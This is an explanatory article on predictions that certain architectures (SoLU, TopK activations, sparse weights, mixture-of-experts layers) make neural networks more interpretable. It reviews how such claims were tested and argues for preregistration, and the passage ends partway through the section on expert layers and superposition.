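# Predictions that an architecture will make neural networks more interpretable, and how they have been tested

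## What is being predicted, and what counts as predicting it in advance

A neural network learns its behavior from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Its developers choose the training procedure and the architecture, which is how the network's parts connect. They don't write the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an answer, and they usually don't know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Most of its methods search for structure in a network that has already been trained. Some researchers have instead proposed designing architectures that make the structure easier to find. They have predicted that particular designs will do this, such as splitting a layer into many small "expert" networks or forcing most of the weights to zero.

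"More interpretable" can mean several things, and a researcher who has already seen the results can often find one that improved. To judge such a prediction, we therefore need terms for what a network might contain, and we need to check whether the prediction was made before the results were known.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple activation function to produce its activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token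 separately through a wide row of neurons. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, or equivalently a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Interpretability researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space: the further the activations reach along it, the more strongly the feature is present. The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three and leaned toward a slightly circular one, that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

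If a feature's direction runs along the axis of one neuron, that neuron alone carries the feature. We have some reason to expect this in an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, have no such basis. One could scramble their axes and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and the model would behave identically, so it is pointless to ask what a single coordinate means.

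Even with a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron responds to one. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two (the measure of their overlap) is −0.5. Let the first direction run along the axis of neuron A. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, then

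- neuron A holds f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃,
- neuron B holds 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃.

Neither neuron stands for one thing. To recover the features, one projects the pair of activations onto each of the three directions and applies ReLU to the results:

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Projections onto the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
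| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, they interfere, and each is recovered at half strength. Three equally strong features cancel completely, leaving the layer in the same state as an empty input, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the layer alone. Superposition is therefore worth the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and they seldom occur together.

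Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained on synthetic data. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

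Polysemantic neurons make it harder to reverse engineer a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. Neurons are the obvious parts to try, but a high activation in a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of its features is present, and disabling the neuron disturbs everything it contributes to. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a much larger set of directions, with only a few active at once. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation and lose information. The paper cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with the reconstruction from an autoencoder of 16 million directions.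 The model's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A network whose own parts were interpretable would avoid both the extra computation and the loss of information.

### Four changes of design

The proposals at issue change the network in one of four ways.

To get *sparse activations*, the designer picks an activation function that leaves few neurons active on any one input. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, while SoLU suppresses smaller activations relative to larger ones.

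A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. Because each expert sees only some of the tokens, researchers hope it will specialize in something a person can name.

In a network with *sparse weights*, most connections are exactly zero whatever the input, either because training penalizes nonzero weights or because the designer prunes the small ones afterwards. There should be fewer paths to trace because there are fewer connections.

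*Locality.* The designer assigns every neuron a position in space and penalizes connections between distant neurons, as in brain-inspired modular training. The penalty favors networks in which neurons that work together are close to each other.

Sharkey and colleagues, who review all four, caution that many attempts to directly make activations interpretable have reduced performance and let superposition "sneak through" in some other form. A design can therefore pass its inventor's chosen test while superposition persists in a form the test doesn't measure.

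### Four outcomes that come apart

Researchers who claim that a design makes a network more interpretable may mean any of four things. The network may have less superposition, or more of its neurons may be monosemantic. It may show structural modularity, with dense connections inside groups of neurons and sparse ones between groups. Or it may show functional modularity, so that disabling a group of units damages one function and spares the others. Each of these results can occur without the others.

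A network can have no superposition and still have no monosemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues start with two features stored in two neurons, one each, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Neuron A now holds 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and neuron B holds 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back recovers the original values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that a network could store features as such mixtures even where the activation function privileges the neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, and a design that eliminated superposition might leave every neuron as mixed as before.

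Conversely, a layer can have some neurons that each represent a single feature and plenty of superposition among the rest. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features went into superposition first, while the most important ones each still had their own dimension.

Structural modularity turns out to be poor evidence of functional modularity, at least in the one small system where Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, controlled the first and measured the second. They built two densely connected sub-networks of 100 neurons each and joined them with an adjustable fraction p of the possible cross-connections. Each half saw its own handwritten digit. The whole had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so the halves needed to exchange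 only a single bit. As their measure of structure they took Q, a standard score that compares the connections within groups with the number expected by chance. For this network

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0 with full cross-connection to nearly 0.5 with almost none. They then measured in three ways whether each half had specialized in its own digit. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the cross-connections exist, they found little or no specialization. Two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than one possible cross-connection in a hundred remained. The third rose earlier, but not substantially until about Q = 0.4. The task is tiny and the numbers will not transfer to language models. Still, the result is enough to block the inference from "the wiring diagram has clusters" to "the clusters do separate jobs".

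A network can be functionally modular without having specialized neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function X and spares Y, and damage to another region does the opposite. They trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks, and focused on two tasks with no shared requirements. In networks with an activation function called tanh, removing the neurons that seemed specialized for one task damaged the other so much that the index of double dissociation was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. When they rotated the activation space and removed a set of directions instead of a set of neurons, the index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they also allowed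 skewed axes.

Changing the activation function from tanh to softplus moved the separation between the two tasks onto single neurons. Softplus networks already scored 0.59 at the level of single neurons, and 74% of their neurons were specialized for one of the two tasks, against 30% in the tanh networks. Both kinds of network have modules, but a researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that only softplus creates them.

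Rotations give the search more freedom than assignments of neurons do, and skewed axes give it still more, so some rise in the score is expected from that freedom alone. Saha and colleagues score on held-out data to guard against this. Their results on vision and language models are less direct, because the main evaluation there is based on which images or sentences lie close together in each set of directions, not on the loss of a function.

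### Preregistration

A comparison of two architectures can produce many numbers, because there are four outcomes, several ways to measure each, and a choice of layers, model sizes and thresholds. Some of these numbers will favor the new design by luck. If 20 independent measures each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The reported results can be misleading even when researchers are honest. A researcher who notices that the effect is clearest in the middle layers and reports those layers may sincerely believe that they were always the right place to look.

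The standard protection is preregistration, in which the researcher records the prediction, the measure and the pass mark in a dated, unalterable form before the data exist, or at least before anyone has examined them. Readers can then compare the plan with the report and spot two bad practices. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), which concerns natural language processing, distinguishes fishing expeditions, in which researchers keep the hypothesis and vary the experiment until the results agree, from "harking" (hypothesizing after the results are known), in which they keep the experiment and change the hypothesis.

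Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s, but mainly to help recruit patients. According to Søgaard and colleagues, preregistration in its present sense began in parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a scheme under which experimenters would define their problem, hypotheses and design before starting. The World Medical Association now requires every clinical study to be registered before the first subject joins, and preregistration has become common in psychology.

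Machine learning came to preregistration late. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found four that mentioned it. They drew up lists of preregistration questions for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 tried a version of this. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests the more modest step of stating in advance which training settings the search will cover, since an unbounded search will sooner or later produce the desired result.

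*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal. Its motivating example is predicting how often users will repost a message on social media. A model can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a message will get at least ten reposts, because very few messages get that many. When the question is how many reposts a message will get, the same model and data explain about 35% of the variation. An author who can choose between these questions after seeing the results can report only the more impressive one.

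The template has two stages because machine-learning researchers need room to experiment while they build a model. Before any training, they write down the research question, the outcome, the inputs, the make-up of the training and test data, the planned transformations, the metrics and the baselines. After training, but before using the test data, they record the final method, its settings and random seeds, whether they have already looked at the test data, and every departure from the first form. A time-stamped entry in the project's code repository is enough to establish the date. For an architecture comparison, the first form would have to name the measure of interpretability, the layers it covers and the ordinary network used as the baseline.

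Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the preregistration template in 90-minute sessions to plan a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to a definite choice, and the researchers judged that without the template some would have tried two framings of the problem and kept the better one. Even after an explanation of why they should not go back to the test data, half described doing so when asked how they would respond to a disappointing test result. This would have spoiled the estimate unless fully reported. All but one student saw some benefit in the procedure. A study of six students from one department can show that these temptations exist and that a template prevents some of the resulting choices, but not how much preregistration would improve the literature. Researchers can also preregister a poor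 measure. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, an informal account of the study by co-author Jessica Hullman, concedes that preregistration remains an honor system and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

### The objection from exploration

The main argument against preregistration is that the best discoveries are unplanned. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who said of their own work that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time". In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues between two invented philosophers, the skeptic cites a study of a multilingual language model which found that knowledge transferred best between languages of similar structure. The skeptic asks how the researchers could have foreseen even which comparison would be interesting. Much of interpretability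 research is similarly exploratory, with researchers examining a network to see what is there.

The reply to this objection is that exploratory work doesn't have to be preregistered, only labeled as exploratory, and its findings then become hypotheses for a second study. Gelman and Loken themselves recommend following a positive result with a preregistered replication on new data where feasible. This is often feasible for predictions about architecture, at least at small scale, because the experimenter can train new networks from new random starting points. The objection therefore counts against requiring preregistration for all research, but very little against asking for it once somebody claims that a design has a particular effect.

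Two other difficulties from the dialogue are harder to answer. The first is that a researcher who already has a result can search older papers for a remark that anticipated it, then present that remark as the hypothesis being tested. For example, Elhage and colleagues say in their introduction that their findings might suggest a theory for the performance of mixture-of-experts models. A researcher with almost any result about experts and superposition could cite that sentence as the prediction. The second is that these claims are easier to support than to refute. "Expert layers make neurons more monosemantic" usually means that some version of them does, in some setting. One success supports the claim, but refuting it would require every version to fail. A preregistered failure therefore counts against the version tested, within the scope stated in advance, but does not refute the broader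 claim.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should reserve preregistration for research where errors could do serious harm, because elsewhere in language technology others can quickly repeat an experiment and correct any errors. They allow that training very large language models might be an exception. Their argument is reasonable for experiments that need little compute, but less convincing when each data point is a large trained model.

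### Three grades of advance statement

Few predictions about interpretable architectures were entered in a registry, so sorting them into three grades is more useful than dividing them into registered and unregistered.

**Preregistration** is the strict case: prediction, measure and pass mark on record, with a date, before the data exist or before anyone examines them.

A **published prediction** is one that appeared in earlier work and that someone tested later without fixing a measure or a pass mark beforehand. For example, Sharkey and colleagues write that, given enough experts and sparse enough activation, experts "may become individually interpretable". The date of this prediction is not in dispute, but whoever tests it must decide how many experts are enough, how sparse the activation must be, and what counts as interpretable.

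A **same-paper hypothesis** first appears in the paper that reports its test. It may well have come before the experiment, but readers cannot check. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests deserve caution when researchers are testing a method they invented: they know it better than its rivals, they want it to do well, and the data they report may already have guided its design. Lange and colleagues examined 115 biostatistics articles that evaluated methods, and 106 of these included a method introduced in the same article. Only one article stated explicit hypotheses, although many described their results as "expected". Biostatistics is a different field, but people who build an interpretable architecture also tend to be the first to test it.

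Claims in the same paper can differ in how far they were predicted in advance. When Saha and colleagues found separable functions in their tanh networks, they were testing a published prediction, because Driscoll and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that such networks have functional structure that doesn't align with individual neurons. But Saha and colleagues themselves chose the index that decided the result. Most of the claims about sparse activations, expert layers, sparse weights and locality are also either published predictions or hypotheses stated in the same paper that tests them, and preregistered tests of them are rare.

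## An activation function designed to give interpretable neurons: SoLU

In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic published *Softmax Linear Units*, the first large test of a prediction about sparse activations. They changed the activation function of an otherwise ordinary transformer and asked whether people could then make sense of more of its neurons. The team, several of whom wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* later that year, already suspected that superposition was the reason MLP neurons were so hard to interpret. They reasoned that if neurons had to compete with one another to be active, training would push features onto single neurons. They proposed and tested this idea in the same paper, so it counts as a same-paper hypothesis.

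### Making neurons compete

The baseline was GELU, a common activation function that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns a neuron's input into a number between 0 and 1, so GELU passes large inputs almost unchanged and shuts off strongly negative ones. Each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

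Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax gives each neuron a share, exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over the layer, and SoLU multiplies each input by its share. The shares add up to 1, and because the exponential grows so fast, the neuron with the largest input gets most of the total.

In a layer of four neurons, a feature that lies on one neuron might give the input (4, 0, 0, 0). Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95. SoLU therefore returns roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which the paper rounds to (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over all four neurons might give the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Every share is then ¼, so SoLU returns (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

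The second input was weaker than the first, but a spread-out feature shrinks more even when the two inputs are equally strong. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has length 4, the same as (4, 0, 0, 0), and it comes out as (½, ½, ½, ½), with length 1. A feature on one neuron keeps 95% of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four keeps a quarter, and one spread evenly over 100 would keep 1%. This creates pressure during training to put features on single neurons, where later layers can still detect them.

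### The cost, and the repair that undid part of the design

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of drop, since a network that benefits from superposition should perform worse when its design makes superposition harder.

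Elhage and colleagues eliminated the loss in performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed as well as baseline models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Results on individual tests were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

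They had added LayerNorm to keep the activations at a convenient scale. They came to believe that it also let superposition back in, and a small example shows how. Compare a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a weaker one shared by two, (1, 1, 0, 0):

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | 2 |
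| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU made the shared feature about seven times weaker than the single-neuron feature, and LayerNorm restored them to about the same strength. When a strong single-neuron feature is present, it dominates the list of activations and the small ones stay small. Without one, LayerNorm enlarges the small activations, so the next layer can read features that SoLU had almost erased.

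The algebra is more awkward still. All the softmax shares have the same denominator, and LayerNorm cancels any factor common to the whole list, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The softmax denominator, which was meant to make the neurons compete, doesn't affect the repaired network's output. It does change the activations just before LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers examined.

### The blinded rating

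Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons from each of these ten models and 60 more from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Three of them rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages of text in which it fired strongly, with the firings shaded by strength, and had one to two minutes to look for a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each came from, which mattered because they were evaluating their own method.

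In the models with 1 to 40 layers, raters quickly found a clear hypothesis for about 35% of the baseline neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models the figures were 33% and 42%, a gap of about five neurons out of the 60 rated per model, which chance could easily produce. The gain may be smaller because neurons in bigger models represent subtler concepts that a rater can't recognize in two minutes, or because SoLU works less well in deep networks, but the ratings can't show which.

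The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from LayerNorm rather than the activation function, although 60 neurons are too few to say how much. One rater, who was less willing to overlook small activations, accepted only about 20% of the baseline neurons, while the other two each accepted about 40%. Each rater accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

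Closer inspection supported the interpretations of some neurons. In the one-layer model, one neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its outgoing weights made mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, as expected of a neuron that detects base64. Early layers of larger models contained separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The team had made almost no progress in understanding early-layer neurons in ordinary models.

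### Features in the small activations

To look for features that LayerNorm might have let through, Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples, from across the range of activation strengths, by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to left or right after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind and covered only one neuron, so this check is much weaker evidence than the rating, but the result matches what one would expect from the algebra.

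Elhage and colleagues interpreted their results to mean that a SoLU network has two tiers of features. Some are represented by single neurons and are easy to see, while others are spread weakly over many neurons and take effect only when LayerNorm amplifies them. The neurons that raters examined did become more interpretable, but the remaining features may have become harder to find than in an ordinary network, because their activations are small enough to ignore. The researchers still thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. They also took the results as some circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance recovered once the network could superpose features again.

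They later warned that the measure, which relies on strong activations, shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. This makes it a poor guide to the whole neuron when an architecture, such as SoLU, is designed to make strong activations clean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and gives this as a reason to try constraints on the whole network, such as sparse weights.

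### The 2023 counterexample

Researchers at Anthropic gave up on the approach in October 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that they had tried several ways of forcing activations to be sparse during training, up to allowing only one active neuron at a time. That limit eliminates superposition, because features can no longer share combinations of neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and uses a small example to explain why this happened.

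Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, no two of which are ever present together. Each feature determines the next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when A is present, for a loss of 0. In the other three quarters of cases, it has to divide its probability evenly among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

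An on/off neuron can carry at most one bit of information, and only if it is on half the time. A neuron that fires on A alone is on a quarter of the time and carries 0.81 bits. Every additional fraction of a bit lowers the cross-entropy loss, whether or not the groups of inputs that turn neurons on make sense to a person.

The result depends on the loss function. If one scores the same predictions by squared error instead, the difference disappears:

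| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Bricken and colleagues argued that, under squared error, a monosemantic solution may have the same loss as a polysemantic one, or even a lower loss when some features matter more than others. Because language models don't train on squared error, the researchers concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which do train on squared error.

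The counterexample refutes the claim that sparse activations are sufficient for monosemantic neurons. It doesn't show how polysemantic a sparse language model will be, and it is consistent with a rise from 35% to 60%. It also assumes a shortage of neurons, with only one for four features. With four neurons, the model could represent each feature with its own neuron and bring the loss to zero, so combining two features in one neuron wouldn't reduce the loss further.

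### Networks with neurons to spare

Having enough neurons doesn't guarantee monosemantic ones either. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated synthetic data with 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. They trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features, using a squared-error loss. To test the neurons, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from a single feature.

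Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps in training) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. At low learning rates, most neurons were polysemantic. An experimenter who trained only one network with each of two activation functions could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the activation function.

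The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one acts as a threshold that keeps the neuron from firing when unrelated features produce a weak response. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron fired, and let them drift upward during training until neurons began to fire. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. A direct penalty on activations worked about as well. A group of 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions.

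These results are encouraging, but they come from models trained with squared-error loss, a case the 2023 argument excludes. When Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU in the same setup, it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result. They also tried removing connections at random to reduce the computation the extra neurons need, but this raised the loss considerably.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks that had at least as many neurons as features. The initial weights are random, so each feature is by chance connected most strongly to one neuron. A penalty on activations strengthens that connection and suppresses the others until only that neuron represents the feature. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, it may end up representing both.

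One can estimate how often this happens. With n features and m neurons, a given pair of features has a 1/m chance of sharing its leading neuron, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In about half of the pairs that share a neuron, both features push it in the same direction, so they interfere and training separates them. In the other half, they push it in opposite directions without interfering, and both stay, which leaves roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 neurons and still about 4 with 4,096. The simulations agreed with this estimate.

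The penalty that locks two features together here is the same kind that designers use to get one neuron per feature. The estimate assumes that the features never occur together. If they did, a shared neuron would receive opposite pushes that cancel, and training would have a reason to separate the features. Because features can come to share a neuron by accident, a researcher who wants to demonstrate superposition has to recover more features from a layer than it has neurons, as Shi and colleagues point out.

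### TopK and gated neurons

Although Anthropic reversed course, other researchers returned to sparse activations in 2025 and 2026. Most used TopK, which leaves no small activations for a later step to enlarge.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied TopK to the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values in all but the last two layers. They used entropy to measure how widely each neuron's activation spreads over the vocabulary. Entropy was about 6–7 in the TopK models and mostly 8–9.5 in the ordinary ones, so the TopK neurons were more selective. However, the comparison favors TopK, because the hidden states of an ordinary transformer have no privileged basis and there was little reason to expect any single coordinate to be selective. A neuron that responds to two unrelated words would also have low entropy.

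In Takahashi and colleagues' largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although they describe the loss of performance as modest. Guessing would give about 25%.

A better-controlled test comes from Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*. They put TopK inside the MLP layers of a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and trained 35 versions with different widths and values of k. Their main model keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini write a description from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to sort 20 new examples into ten where the neuron fired and ten where it was silent. This includes the negative examples that the SoLU raters lacked. The score is the average accuracy over 100 neurons:

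| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Ordinary ReLU model with the same loss (1,024 neurons per layer) | 0.61 |
| Ordinary ReLU model of the same width (8,192 neurons per layer) | 0.67 |
| TopK model (8 of 8,192 active) | 0.87 |

One baseline, an ordinary model with the same loss, scores far lower than the TopK model, so the TopK model's score isn't explained by its being a worse language model. The other baseline shows that width alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. Keeping the loss constant with fewer active neurons requires a wider layer. By the paper's fitted formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 takes about 2.3 times the width.

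This is the strongest evidence so far that activation sparsity makes neurons easier to describe, but it seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience with one-at-a-time activations. One possible reason is that 8,192 neurons per layer are plentiful for the stories' small world, so the shortage in the 2023 example is less severe. All 35 models started from the same random seed, which is a weakness given how much Jermyn and colleagues' results varied between training runs. Another limitation is that active examples were sampled in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations count for less.

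Most current language models use gated neurons rather than ReLU or TopK. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. The activation function is ReLU in ReGLU and a smooth relative of ReLU in SwiGLU. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of neuron in networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on synthetic data that fell into 25 clusters. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lined up with the directions that matter for one cluster. Its monosemanticity score is the share of its squared activation that comes from that cluster, so a neuron that fired equally on all 25 would score 0.04.

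| Neuron type | Active neurons | Share of these that are specialized | Mean score of specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.654 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.442 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.945 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.665 |

Which activation function ranks first depends on the measure. ReGLU has the highest score and GELU the largest share of specialized neurons. ReLU has the most specialized neurons that also get more than half of their activation from their own cluster, with roughly 400 against 170 for ReGLU. The ranking also isn't stable across datasets. With 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, ReLU's score rose to 0.969, almost level with ReGLU's 0.985. Abedsoltan and colleagues set out to study how networks learn clustered data, not to pick the most interpretable activation function, and their results don't show which one a language model should use.

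### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

The case for SoLU began from the belief that neurons in ordinary transformers are a poor unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a standard Meta model with SwiGLU neurons. They looked for circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a task. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like …", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not "managers". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average values.

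About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce almost the whole effect, and disabling them removed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder directions were no smaller. Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they measured the output of the MLP layer, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with the sparse autoencoder circuits.

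Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

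This weakens the premise of SoLU but doesn't overturn it. The neurons in a small circuit may not be monosemantic. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in other texts, which the researchers didn't check. They also chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But finding small circuits in a new architecture is no longer enough to show that it is more interpretable, because an ordinary architecture may have them too when researchers measure it in the right place.

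Arora and colleagues suggest that architecture may still have helped. Gated neurons may have let transformers hold more features while keeping activations sparse, and mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly. This is a conjecture, because Llama 3.1 8B has no expert layers and they trained no ungated model for comparison.

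## The prediction that expert layers reduce superposition, tested in toy models

The prediction comes from a 2022 paper on toy models by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition". They didn't say how large the reduction would be or which ordinary network to compare against. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested the prediction in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), using the same kind of toy networks that had inspired it.

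### The argument from 2022

Superposition is useful when neurons are scarce, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that neurons are scarce because computation is limited. In an ordinary ("dense") network, adding neurons adds computation, because the network computes every neuron for every input, including the many that turn out to be inactive.

Suppose features A and B are each present in 1% of inputs and never occur together. One shared neuron would be active on 2% of inputs, and two dedicated neurons would be active on 1% each, for the same total activity. A dense network computes every neuron on every input, so the dedicated pair takes twice as much computation. If the network computed only the neurons that fire, both arrangements would take the same amount, and the dedicated pair would be better because it keeps A and B separate.

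Superposition therefore exploits the gap between features, which are rare, and neurons, which the network computes all the time. Expert layers leave less of this gap to exploit because they skip neurons that are unlikely to matter. In the paper's examples, the network can skip neurons specific to German on French text and neurons about Harry Potter on scientific papers.

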